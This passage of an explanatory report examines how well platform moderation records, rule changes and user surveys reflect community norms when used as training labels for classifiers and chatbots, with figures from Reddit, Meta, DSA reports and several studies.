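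The researchers again selected comments flagged by at least 80 of the 97 community classifiers. Three crowd workers who had passed a test then judged each comment in a sample. Only about one in five of the flagged comments broke a macro norm, so agreement among classifiers is weak evidence of a violation. Of the comments they checked below the threshold, about 1% were violations. To measure the uncertainty, they randomly resampled both the comments and the judgments 1,000 times and recalculated the result each time.

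"Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities" estimated that 6.25% of the comments still online from 2016–17 (95% confidence interval 5.36% to 7.13%) broke a macro norm, meaning a norm enforced across most of Reddit. For December 2020 the estimate was 4.28% (2.50% to 6.26%). Moderators had removed 4.86% of all violations in the earlier period, or about one in twenty, and 10.54% in the later one.

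Moderators missed some kinds of violation much more often than others. In 2016–17, they removed 35% of pornographic links and 26% of comments that abused or criticised moderators, but only about 4% of misogynistic or vulgar comments. Software catches links easily, and moderators have an interest in comments about themselves. Removal rates are therefore no better a guide to a norm's moral importance than the number of communities that enforce it.

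Some of these comments may not have bothered the people who read them. The crowd workers judged each comment without its thread, and some communities welcome things that the macro norms forbid. But leaving out political and adult communities lowered the 2016–17 figure only to 5.26%. Violations also received lower average vote scores than comments in general (7.3 against 10.3), which suggests some disapproval. Their average was still positive, though, so a developer couldn't use votes alone to separate violations from accepted comments. The study didn't count violations of norms specific to one community, so the total could be higher.

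Wei and colleagues found similarly wide variation when they estimated recall for personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022. Recall was at most 9.9% in r/politics and 83.6% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the researchers didn't have the text of every removed comment and counted each removal as a correctly caught attack. This assumption matters most for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If one in ten of its removals were personal attacks, recall would be about a third.

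### What moderators approve

Prevalence estimates indicate how many violations remain among the kept posts. A developer also needs examples of acceptable posts that look like violations, and can find them in approved content.

Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, obtained approvals from Reddit communities that choose to publish their moderation logs through a bot. A log covers only the past 90 days, so Samory collected entries for more than two years, gathering over four million actions. The study covers 49 English-language communities with at least 100 approved and 100 removed comments each. For comparison, Samory added unreviewed comments from the same communities.

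The approved comments included sarcasm, swearing, accusations and arguments about race, gender and ideology. About 11% were about moderation itself, and some of these accused moderators of abusing their power. Models that learn to associate the word "mod" with removal would probably flag many such comments.

On most measures of tone and vocabulary, approved comments were closer to removed comments than to never-reviewed ones. They were angrier and more toxic than never-reviewed ones, with more swearing and sexual references. They also had the most complex prose and the highest vote scores of any group, so members often liked comments that moderators had felt a need to check. But when Samory used a language model to compare what the comments were about, approved comments were closer to removed ones in some communities and to never-reviewed ones in others.

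Samory then trained simple classifiers, based on word frequencies, to tell removed comments apart from either never-reviewed or approved ones. Each set contained equal numbers of both kinds, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the median accuracy across communities.

| Training examples | Accuracy on removed and never-reviewed comments | Accuracy on removed and approved comments |
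|---|---|---|
| Removed and never-reviewed | 74% | 58% |
| Removed and approved | 60% | 66% |

A developer who tested only on never-reviewed comments would report 74% and miss the drop to 58% on the decisions moderators face. The classifiers trained on never-reviewed comments recognised 46% of approved comments, so they would have removed over half of what moderators chose to keep. They were wrong most often on comments with toxic language, swearing, sexual references or the word "you".

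Approved comments aren't a fair sample of acceptable conduct, since moderators never review most comments. The classifiers trained on them would have removed 41% of never-reviewed comments, and most of those were presumably ordinary conversation. A training set therefore needs both approved and never-reviewed comments, labelled separately.

Most developers have no records of moderator approvals, so Samory tested never-reviewed comments as substitutes. Using those with the lowest vote scores raised the share of approved comments that classifiers recognised from 46% to 54%, and using those most similar to removed comments raised it to 53%. Overall accuracy hardly changed (59% against 58%). The most toxic never-reviewed comments worked worst, probably because many of them were violations that moderators had missed.

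These exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The communities had volunteered for a scheme meant to prevent censorship, so their moderators may tolerate more than most. Samory also excluded comments under 50 characters, including many plain slurs and some spam, and comments on which moderators had reversed their decisions, including some of the hardest cases. A modern language model given the whole thread would probably make fewer mistakes. But if only never-reviewed comments were labeled acceptable in its training data, it would still have few examples of heated comments that moderators allow.

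### Precision and recall in the platforms' own reports

Large platforms now publish precision and recall figures for their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates for DSA transparency reports, partly to make platforms easier to compare. The largest platforms first used them to report on the second half of 2025.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) audited those reports for eight platforms and compared them with the 630 million statements of reasons that the same platforms filed in the EU database. The first three columns of figures below come from the platforms' reports, and the last is calculated from the other three.

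| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
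| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

The last column rests on the fact that every error is either a missed violation or a false alarm. If all three figures describe the same test data, then:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

For the community of 10,000 posts, where accuracy is 0.989, the formula returns the correct 2%. The results for the platforms are approximate because some platforms rounded their figures. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of posts, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least about 0.89. Snapchat may have averaged results from several sets.

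The platforms seem to have measured recall on very different material. If 96% of TikTok's test items broke its rules, they can't be a random sample of its videos. TikTok may have used videos that software had already flagged or reviewers had already opened. If so, its recall of 0.938 leaves out every violation that both missed. The figures for Facebook and for user content on YouTube are more consistent with a sample of everything users post, so Facebook's lower recall could reflect a harder test rather than worse moderation.

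Even with similar test data, platforms could mean different things by recall. Wei and colleagues point out that the DSA doesn't specify which content a platform should test or who decides what counts as a violation. A platform could test all visible content or only what users reported, look for illegal posts or breaches of its own terms, and count posts or views. If it treats its reviewers' past decisions as correct, recall measures agreement with those reviewers, including their mistakes.

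The worked example uses Facebook's precision and recall as if they covered all moderation. But the figures reported under the DSA are for automated systems, and Facebook's human reviewers may catch some of the violations that its software misses. The 4,800 violations left up are therefore an illustration, not an estimate for Facebook.

YouTube's recall of 0.0015 for user content would mean that its systems find 15 of every 10,000 violations. YouTube also reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms. If those actions had the reported precision and recall, users would have posted about 17 billion violations in six months. The recall figure more likely measures something narrower or contains an error. Trujillo and colleagues say only that the gap between user content and ads raises questions about how to interpret the figures.

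The number of removals used in the recall formula is also in doubt. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms, the EU database and the platforms' reports should roughly agree. They do for Facebook, with 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. But LinkedIn filed 150,000 in the database and reported 4 million, Snapchat filed 690,000 and reported 19.8 million, and X filed none and reported 20.9 million. For user content on YouTube, the database had 170,000 and the report had 30 million. For actions that followed users' legal notices, the database count was sometimes the higher one. Snapchat had 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in its report.

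LinkedIn's recall would be about 27 times lower if calculated from the database than from its report, with the same precision and prevalence. Trujillo and colleagues could not establish which source is more accurate. The platforms may have made errors, or counted actions or interpreted the rules differently. Comparing the two sources also can't reveal actions that a platform left out of both.

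## Tracing labels to the rules, laws and business aims behind them

Even a complete count of violations would measure posts against the platform's rules, not against any group's norms. A company has reasons for its rules that a cycling group or a film forum doesn't have. It has to avoid lawsuits, keep advertisers, and get consistent decisions from thousands of reviewers who have never met.

### Why companies write the rules they do

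Some rules come directly from the law. In the EU statements that Kaushal and colleagues analysed, Amazon attributed 4.7% of its terms violations to Germany's packaging law and 3.1% to its law on electrical waste. Few shoppers would think worse of a seller who broke either law. YouTube cited a copyright request in 92.5% of the restrictions for which it gave a legal ground, and Google Maps almost always cited defamation when it gave one. People who complain about copyright infringement or defamation may be able to sue, so these records partly reflect who complains.

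Governments also ask for removals, sometimes citing the platform's own rules instead of a national law. If Meta agrees to such a request, it labels the post a breach of its own standards, just as it would if an ordinary user had reported it. A developer who sees only the label can't tell that a government asked for the removal. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, recommended that Meta publish the number of these requests and their outcomes. In an appendix on the second half of 2025, Meta lists the recommendation as only partly implemented and its work on it as complete.

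Government lists have a more direct effect. The top tier in Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* includes groups and people the United States has designated as terrorists or drug kingpins. Meta removes posts that glorify or support them, and even posts that refer to them unclearly. Meta keeps its full list secret, but *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* explains that a group can come off the list only if it no longer has one of these US designations. Where a listed group also runs schools or contests elections, local people may mention it with respect every day, but a classifier trained on the removals would learn the US government's classification of the group instead of the local view.

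The policy also covered posts that Meta did not want to remove. The Intercept (2023) quoted an internal memo in which Meta acknowledged that its "catch-all" ban on praising listed groups "also removes social and political discourse". To solve this, Meta chose to treat merely mentioning a group differently from glorifying it.

Advertisers influence what platforms pay for as well as what they remove. *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (Southern, 2026) reports that in July 2026 YouTube set out three kinds of content that can stop a channel from earning money. YouTube called this a clarification of existing rules. *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps* (Pal, 2026) links the announcement to protecting advertisers' money from low-effort, AI-generated videos. Viewers may be happy with a channel that loses its income this way.

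Ads face stricter rules than ordinary posts. In a 2024 version of its advertising policy, Meta barred ads that present a protected group, such as a religion or nationality, as a threat to other people's safety or survival. Meta said this rule went beyond its hate speech policy, so it could reject a sentence in an ad but allow the same sentence in a post.

Payment firms have similar power over platforms that sell things. In July 2025 Valve, which runs the games store Steam, added a rule against content that may violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks and banks.

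Large platforms also need rules that many reviewers can apply in the same way. Meta's platforms have more than 15,000 reviewers, according to its *Hateful Conduct*. Meta's *Violence and Incitement* requires two signals for a veiled threat: a threat signal, such as a reference to a historical or fictional act of violence, and a contextual signal, such as a report from the target. Suppose a tenant posts a comment reminding his landlord how a landlord dies in a well-known film. If the landlord reports the comment, it meets both conditions. If only a neighbour reports it, it may meet only the first, and the same words can stay up. A classifier given only the text can't learn this rule, because the text doesn't show who reported the comment.

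Some rules draw distinctions that reviewers in different countries can easily apply the same way, but that few people would use to judge whether a remark was decent. For example, Meta's ban on the most severe attacks exempts attacks on less than half of a protected group, so it prohibits comparing most members of a religion to cockroaches but doesn't cover comparing a third of them.

### One sentence under two versions of a rule

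On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed them "hateful conduct". The previous version dated from February 2024. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) records the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks platforms' terms.

The new text explicitly allows users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta cites political and religious debate about these subjects and the casual use of words like "weird". The old text banned "mentally ill" and "abnormal" as insults against any protected group. Users may now also argue for limiting military, police and teaching jobs by gender or, on religious grounds, by sexual orientation. They may call for excluding people from toilets, sports and certain schools by sex or gender, whereas the old text allowed such calls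 only for health and support groups.

Other bans in the February 2024 text are missing from the current list, though no new rule explicitly allows what they covered. The earlier text prohibited describing women as household objects, calling transgender people "it", denying that a protected group exists, and saying "I hate" or "I don't like" about such a group.

Meta may still ban words that it has deleted from its public rules. The Independent pointed out that the public text only summarises the much more detailed, usually secret rules that reviewers use. Platformer's *Inside Meta's dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* also describes these guidelines. One example that seemed to vanish, the comparison of Black people to farm equipment, had moved to a different part of the document. Some wording also became stricter, and the ban on political exclusion now covers arguing for a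 group's imprisonment.

The table applies the wording of both public texts to five invented sentences.

| Sentence | February 2024 text | January 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| "Gay people are mentally ill." | Banned | Allowed |
| "Catholics are mentally ill." | Banned | Banned |
| "Women should not be allowed to join the army." | Banned | Allowed |
| "I don't like Catholics." | Banned | No longer listed |
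| "Catholics should be locked up." | Not listed | Banned |

A reviewer who removed the first sentence in 2024 and another who kept it in 2026 could both have applied the rules correctly. In a training set, their decisions are opposite labels on the same input. A classifier can't resolve the conflict by learning that "mentally ill" has become acceptable, because the second sentence is still banned. The fourth sentence is harder to label, because Meta no longer lists "I don't like" as an example but still promises in its introduction to remove serious "expressions of contempt or disgust".

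Public opinion about these sentences may not have changed when Meta revised its rules on 7 January. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, told an Australian royal commission in July 2026 that the revision was meant to let people say what others were already saying in Congress and on the news. That standard is for political debate, and it is looser than the one many people would apply to a colleague or a guest. A chatbot trained on the newer labels might learn that calling gay people mentally ill is acceptable, although the label means only that Meta won't remove it.

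### Later revisions

As of late November 2026, Meta's page shows no revision of the hateful conduct rules after January 2025, but Meta has changed other rules.

In September 2025, Facebook revised its human trafficking policy so that it can remove accounts for how they interact with violating accounts, content and groups (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook can now remove accounts for interacting with violating content*). A suspended user may therefore never have posted anything that broke a rule. A developer who labelled all of that user's posts as unacceptable could teach a model to reject posts that broke no rule.

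In spring 2026 Meta tightened its rules on the word "antifa", short for anti-fascism. *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying "Antifa"* (The Intercept, 2026) reports, based on policy documents, that a post containing the word can break the rules if it also contains a threat signal. Some signals are obvious, such as a plan to bring a weapon to an event, but others are as broad as military language or references to historic wars. Meta could therefore restrict a post that compares antifa with Second World War soldiers.

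The change came after President Trump signed an order in September 2025 designating antifa a domestic terrorist organisation. Meta did not tell The Intercept whether it had discussed the rule with his administration, and the article gives no evidence of a government request. A Meta spokesperson pointed to a transparency report from March that mentions the rule but doesn't define the signals. Meta's public page on violence and incitement doesn't mention antifa, so a developer who used it to interpret these removals would miss the rule behind them.

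YouTube has added a restriction that doesn't imply misconduct. It can block a video after someone claims it uses AI to imitate their likeness, but the block carries no strike, YouTube's penalty for breaking its rules. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that creators now see these claims in the same menu as copyright matches. A developer who treated every blocked video as a rule violation would mislabel videos blocked by likeness claims and those blocked by copyright matches.

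### Pooling years and platforms

Developers have an incentive to pool many years of records because more examples usually make a better classifier. But the change log for Meta's hate speech rules lists 25 dated versions between May 2018 and February 2024, eight of them from 2020. Some edits are minor, while others add or remove whole categories. For example, a ban on blaming a protected group for the coronavirus was still in the February 2024 text but has since been removed.

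If w is the share of a sentence's reviewed copies that moderators judged under the old rules, then in the pooled data:

P(removed) = w × P(removed under old rules) + (1 − w) × P(removed under new rules)

Suppose reviewers removed a sentence 90% of the time before a revision and 4% of the time after it, and half the copies come from each period. Reviewers were close to unanimous in both periods, but the pooled removal rate is 47%. A classifier trained on the pooled labels would give the sentence a nearly even chance of removal, and the developer might wrongly conclude that reviewers disagreed about it.

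The periods rarely contribute equal numbers of labels. The Jerusalem Post, citing royal commission figures, reports that Meta removed 5.8 million items from Facebook as hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and acted on 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. If a developer pooled those two quarters, 83% of the removals would follow the old rules.

The new wording explains only part of the drop. Meta also stopped using software to look for many less severe violations and relied more on user reports. The labels alone can't show whether a hostile post stayed up in 2025 because the new rules allowed it or because nobody reported it.

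When a developer sorts the records by date, the date of the decision is a better guide to which rules applied than the date of the post. In the statements that Kaushal and colleagues studied, platforms took an average of 458 days to act on content posted before the EU database opened in September 2023. The rules probably changed during that time for some of those posts.

Pooling records from different platforms causes the same problem. *HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compared hate speech rules across 14 countries and 14 platforms and found that definitions differed widely. It also examined research papers that introduce hate speech data sets, and found that only 8% were aligned with the rules of the platform that supplied the data. A developer who adds such a data set to enforcement records therefore usually adds another definition of hate speech, even if the posts come from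 the same platform.

### The grounds platforms state in the EU database

To keep these rulebooks apart, a developer needs to know which rule each decision applied. The EU database has a field for the stated ground, but 99.8% of the statements from November 2023 simply cited the platform's terms.

Some of that 99.8% may also have been illegal. A death threat can break both the criminal law and the platform's terms, and the terms are easier to cite because they don't vary between EU countries. Amazon filed removals made under German packaging and electrical waste law as breaches of its terms. Content filed as illegal may also have broken only a platform's own rules. For 47% of the content it filed as illegal, X gave the legal ground as "NsfwAdultContent", which looks like an internal policy tag and names no law. A developer training a model to recognise illegal content could not rely on this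 field to tell whether content was legal or illegal.

The reasons platforms give are often too general to identify a rule. Facebook cited a violation of "sections 3.2" for every breach of its terms, and used the same sentence for content it filed as illegal. TikTok was more specific, attributing about a third of its terms violations to harassment and bullying, but for another quarter it wrote only "Community Guidelines". Platforms can add a link to the rule they applied, but left that field empty 99.9% of the time.

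Many of the more specific grounds have little to do with how people treat one another. Google Shopping filed more than half of all the statements, and 37% of those cited its most common ground, promotional text laid over a product image. That one ground therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of all the decisions in the sample. The data cover only ten days, before smaller platforms had to report, so the proportions may have changed since.

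### Attempts to match decisions with clauses

Researchers have tried to recover the missing rule from platforms' published terms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) describes two earlier studies that did this for individual platforms. Aspromonte and colleagues used language models to explain statements by finding relevant sections of the terms. Eßer and Spanakis matched TikTok's statements with the closest clause and annotated 100 of them. They found that the statements and clauses were often very broad, so even a correct match might reveal little about what the user did wrong.

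In a paper published in October 2026, Ranucci and colleagues tested whether the database's 17 categories fit the rules that platforms write, rather than matching individual statements with clauses. They split 447 English-language policy documents from 31 services into passages and had the language model GPT-4.1 assign each passage to any categories it matched. The most common category was a catch-all, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which made up 21.4% of the assignments. It often appeared alongside a specific category, although a catch-all should be needed only when nothing else fits.

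The model's results are weak evidence. One researcher, who had no legal training, checked 75 passages by hand and agreed with only about 30% of the specific categories the model assigned. The percentages by type of service also differ between the paper's text and its table.

The database's own definitions, which anyone can check, provide stronger evidence. The catch-all's official subcategories include nudity, age restrictions and goods that a platform doesn't allow. These subcategories overlap with specific categories such as the protection of minors and unsafe products, so two platforms could remove the same post for the same reason and correctly file it under different categories. The list also has no specific category for rules that don't concern harm, such as requiring sellers to verify their identity.

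The paper mistakenly treats the 99.8% figure as the share of statements in the database's catch-all category. Kaushal and colleagues measured the share that cited the platform's terms. A platform can cite its terms and still choose a specific category, such as illegal or harmful speech, so the categories are less empty than the paper suggests, even if they overlap.

The policy documents came from a European Commission archive that keeps successive versions of platforms' terms. A developer who knows the date of a decision could use such an archive to find the version in force at the time. But for a Facebook removal under "sections 3.2", the developer would still have an entire rulebook to search for the relevant rule.

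### Where rules and norms agree

Most people would condemn much of what platforms ban. Meta's rules prohibit death threats, kidnapping and recruiting people for trafficking, and few communities, if any, would welcome these. Platforms also have a commercial reason to follow common norms, since users may leave a service they find disgusting.

Companies also consult outsiders. Meta's *Community Standards* says the rules draw on public feedback and on advice from experts in technology, public safety and human rights. Its *Safety policies* describes work with outside experts to refine them. These are the company's descriptions of its own work, but in at least one case consultation led to a specific change. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update* explains that the company narrowed its ban on praise after hearing that the definition was too broad.

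Consulting people doesn't guarantee that a rule matches anyone's norms, because they may want different things. Good told the royal commission that, after the attacks of 7 October 2023, Jewish users complained to Meta about losing posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism. Jewish advocacy groups have since reported seeing more antisemitic content on Meta's platforms. A rule that removes fewer posts helps with the first complaint but may make the second problem worse.

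Agreement between independent rule-makers is better evidence of a social norm than a company's account of its consultations. For instance, volunteer moderators remove slurs and personal attacks across most of Reddit, and Meta bans many of them too.

How long a rule has lasted is another clue to why it exists. Meta's change log begins in 2018, and the early rules it records banned mocking victims of hate crimes and comparing people to animals widely seen as inferior. Both bans are still in force after more than two dozen versions, which suggests that they reflect more than the passing interests of one company. A rule's removal is weaker evidence that it reflected only such interests. Meta's early rules also banned comparing people to faeces, and Meta removed that example in January 2025, but people compared to faeces presumably mind as much as before.

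## Comparing moderators' decisions with what users think

Asking a community's members is a more direct way to find out whether removals match its norms. A researcher can show members posts that moderators have already ruled on, without revealing the outcomes, and ask what they would have done.

Comparing members' answers with moderators' decisions requires two measurements. The share of posts that each group would remove shows whether members are more lenient than moderators. The correlation between members' support for removing a post and the moderators' decision shows whether the two groups object to the same posts. If moderators removed every post that at least a tenth of members disliked, the correlation could be high even though most members would have kept most of the removed posts.

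### Rules and their application on r/ChangeMyView

For *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) approached the moderators of 20 large Reddit communities. Most were uneasy about giving outsiders access to private moderation data, and only r/ChangeMyView's moderators agreed to the whole study. Users there post opinions they are willing to reconsider, and others try to change their minds. Posters award a point called a delta to commenters who persuade them.

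The researchers collected 441,000 comments from the community over three months in 2021, along with users' reports and moderators' actions. In spring 2022 they sent survey links to 8,376 people who had commented there, and 798 completed the survey. All lived in the United States. The researchers chose each comment by picking one of the community's five rules at random and then a comment that someone had reported for breaking it, which gave them 1,876 comments.

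Each participant read five comments, each shown with the original post and any comment it replied to. For each one, they said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the real moderators would do. They saw the rules only after this, and rated their support for each from 1 to 5. Finally, they reread the comments and marked any rules that applied. The survey could therefore separate support for a rule from support for the way moderators apply it.

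The table gives the average support for each rule. The other two columns are calculated from the study's counts for comments that two users rated.

| Rule | Average support (1–5) | Users who would remove a reported comment | Comments on which the two users directly disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replies must challenge the poster's view | 4.5 | 36% | 43% |
| No rudeness or hostility | 4.1 | 43% | 37% |
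| No accusations of bad faith | 3.5 | 26% | 28% |
| Award deltas when persuaded, and don't misuse them | 4.5 | 12% | 15% |
| Comments must contribute something meaningful | 4.1 | 33% | 32% |

More than 70% of participants rated their support at 4 or 5 for every rule except the ban on accusing people of bad faith. One moderator said the team adopted that rule "precisely because so many users disagreed" that such accusations were rude.

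Support for individual removals was much weaker. Moderators removed 80% of the comments reported for failing to challenge the poster, while participants expected them to remove 39%. The correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions was .15 for that rule (95% credible interval .02 to .27). It was highest, at .45 (.31 to .59), for the rule on deltas, where moderators often give a warning before removing anything.

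Users were hardly better at predicting what moderators would do. Their predictions had a correlation of .89 with their own opinions, so many may have assumed that moderators shared their views. Because people who back a rule may not know how strictly moderators enforce it, their support is weak evidence that they would approve of the resulting labels.

Fewer than one in ten people who received a link completed the survey. Compared with everyone invited, respondents had older accounts, commented less and had fewer comments removed by moderators. Koshy and colleagues adjusted for these differences with multilevel regression and poststratification, which barely changed the results. They modelled how answers varied with account age, recent activity, recent removals and whether the person moderated any community, then used the model to predict the answers of a group with the same mix of these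 traits as the community's commenters.

The adjustment can't correct for traits that the researchers didn't measure, such as general distrust of authority. The survey also missed people who only read posts and people who had left the community. If some left because they disliked the moderation, the survey overstates how much users and moderators agree.

The study covered only reported comments, so at least one person had objected to each. Agreement across all comments would almost certainly be higher, because most comments bother nobody. But reported comments make up most of the moderators' work, so a developer who uses their decisions as labels depends heavily on cases like these.

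### What the correlation means for a trained model

A correlation of .45 means that users' opinions account for about 20% of the variation in moderators' decisions. At .15 the figure is about 2%. To see what this means for individual labels, let s be the share of users who would remove a given comment, and q the share of comments that moderators removed. Then:

correlation = (average s for removed comments − average s for kept comments) × √(q(1 − q)) ÷ standard deviation of s

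Moderators removed 80% of the comments reported for not challenging the poster, while the share of users who would support removing a given comment averaged about 36%. If that share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across comments and its correlation with moderators' decisions is .15, then on average 37.5% of users would support removing a comment that moderators removed, and 30% would support removing one that they kept. With a correlation of .45, the averages would be 40.5% and 18%. In both cases, most users would have kept the typical removed comment.

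A model that copied every decision would correlate with users' opinions as well as the moderators do. A model that learned only the general pattern might do slightly better, because it would average out individual moderators' occasional mistakes. But if all the moderators are stricter than users, training on more of their decisions would only make the model reproduce that strictness more precisely.

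The labels still suit a moderation filter. But a chatbot trained on them as if they showed what the community finds acceptable might treat a friendly "I agree with you" as misconduct, even though most members of r/ChangeMyView would allow many such replies.

### Users, software and professionals on ten comments

Volunteer moderators at least belong to the community they moderate. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) instead compared users' judgments with those of paid professionals and an AI system, using real comments from the US news site AOL. OpenWeb, which runs AOL's comment sections, surveyed 863 registered users by email. They judged ten comments, two each for violence, doxxing (exposing someone's private information), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks.

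Users would have published about 66% of the comments. The professionals published five of the ten. The AI system's initial decision was to publish seven. It could publish a comment and send it for checking, or hold it until a person approved it.

Users agreed with the AI system in 65% of their decisions and with the professionals in 54%. Part of that difference arises because the AI system was about as lenient as the users. Given how often each side published, chance alone would produce about 56% agreement with the AI system and 50% with the professionals. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was low for both the AI system (.19) and the professionals (.09).

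Hate speech caused the most division. The AI system and the professionals disagreed on both hate speech comments. Users were almost evenly split on one, with 50.3% in favour of publishing it. The AI system published the other and the professionals blocked it. 58% of users would have published it.

Ten comments are too few to show that users generally agree more with software than with professionals. The AI system's entire advantage comes from the four comments on which it and the professionals disagreed, and one doxxing comment accounts for more than half of that advantage. The survey also left out the thread and the article. Participants were unpaid volunteers, and OpenWeb designed and ran the survey, with some input from Barnoy. The comparison included only comments that reached a human moderator.

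The users' reasons may be more useful than their votes. When users chose to publish a comment, they judged it "not toxic" 38% of the time, considered it toxic but not enough to justify removal 35% of the time, and appealed to free speech 8% of the time. Users wanted removal in only 34% of all their decisions, but they saw something wrong in about 57% if we include the comments they considered toxic but would still have published.

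A developer who asks people only whether a post should come down will miss many of the norms those people recognise. Someone may think a remark is rude, expect others to agree, and still prefer to leave it up. The judgment of rudeness is probably the more useful label for a chatbot, which has to choose its own words.

### What people in ten countries want removed

Large public surveys show more support for removal, at least for extreme posts. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded punishment. They based it on an example of hate speech in the rules of X, formerly Twitter. The survey randomly assigned each participant a version in which the author was attacking someone of a different ethnic group, gender or sexual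 orientation.

About 72% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account. Another 21% preferred a warning label or reduced visibility, and about 7% would have done nothing. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France.

The target of the post made little difference overall, but it mattered more in the United States. When the post attacked someone's gender, 48% of Americans supported removal or suspension, compared with 84% of South Africans. A developer who labelled that post by majority vote would mark it "kept" in the United States and "removed" in South Africa.

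Opinion also varied within countries. In most of them, people on the political right were less likely to support removal or suspension, but ideology made no clear difference in Slovakia or South Africa. Views on free speech made a difference in all ten. In Sweden and the United States, those most concerned with preventing harm were 30 percentage points more likely to favour removal or suspension than those most committed to free speech. A national average therefore leaves out disagreements that a model would need to represent.

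The same research group also surveyed people about general principles in October and November 2024. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) published the results in *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025). Overall, 79% of respondents wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence, compared with 63% of Americans. Only 17% of respondents overall would allow users to post offensive content to criticise certain groups.

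The AOL users were less inclined to remove content than these respondents, and would have published two-thirds of the comments. This is partly because Theocharis and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme post, while the AOL comments were typical of what moderators see. The gap is also smaller among Americans. Just over half of the Americans surveyed wanted the extreme post or its author removed, and the AOL users chose removal in 46% of their decisions on hate speech. As on r/ChangeMyView, people may agree on a principle but disagree about ordinary cases, which are much more common in an enforcement record.

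Surveys like this also measure personal opinions rather than the mutual expectations that sustain a social norm. In the TUM survey, 59% considered rudeness, intolerance or hate unavoidable on social media, and 65% expected aggressive replies if they expressed their views. Many people evidently object to conduct they also expect. A developer looking for norms would need to ask respondents how many others they think would object too.

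### Complaints from people who lost posts

People who have had a post removed know more than most about how moderators behave, but they also have the strongest reason to complain. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of a removal. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it happened. Koshy and colleagues, citing the same survey, add that 60% called the removal unfair and 73% had not expected it.

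Users whose posts have just been removed are poor judges of whether the posts should have stayed up. About 8% of those invited responded, and angry users may have been more willing to respond. Participants were also mostly young and male. The researchers didn't check whether the removals were justified, and didn't think they could because they were outsiders to the communities.

The figure for surprise is more reliable than the figure for unfairness, because respondents to the r/ChangeMyView survey, who were judging strangers' comments and had nothing at stake, also expected far fewer removals than moderators made. Jhaver and colleagues also found that people who had read the rules or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. The explanations may have persuaded them, or moderators may explain the clearest violations more often.

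Public comments about moderators offer evidence on a larger scale, without a survey. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, used a language model to classify 1.89 million Reddit posts and comments in which users discussed their own community's moderators. About 40% were negative and 9% positive. In most types of community, removing an extra 3% of content was associated with a 9-percentage-point rise in the negative share. News communities were an exception, so strict enforcement doesn't always mean that moderators disagree with their members.

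This method measures how people feel about moderators in general, so a developer can't use it to find out which removals users dispute. The model matched human labels only 72% of the time. Moderators may also remove criticism of themselves, as the Reddit studies of the word "mod" suggest, and satisfied members have little reason to bring up moderation.

### Explaining low agreement

When users and moderators disagree, the moderators may have made a mistake, but the users may instead have lacked information, or the community may have no shared norm for the moderators to follow. The moderators may also have been protecting a few members from the rest. A developer would need different data to test each explanation.

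| Possible explanation | Data to collect | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A moderator made a mistake | Fresh judgments from several moderators who can't see the outcome | Other moderators also reject the decision |
| Moderators share a standard that members reject | The same judgments, plus answers from members who know the rules and the context | Moderators agree with one another, but informed members don't agree with them |
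| Users lacked information | Users' answers before and after they see the rules, the thread and past decisions | Their answers move towards the moderators' |
| The community has no single norm | Many ratings of each post, with some people asked twice | People repeat their own answers but differ from one another |
| Moderators protected a minority | Separate ratings from the people a post targets | Those people side with the moderators against the majority |

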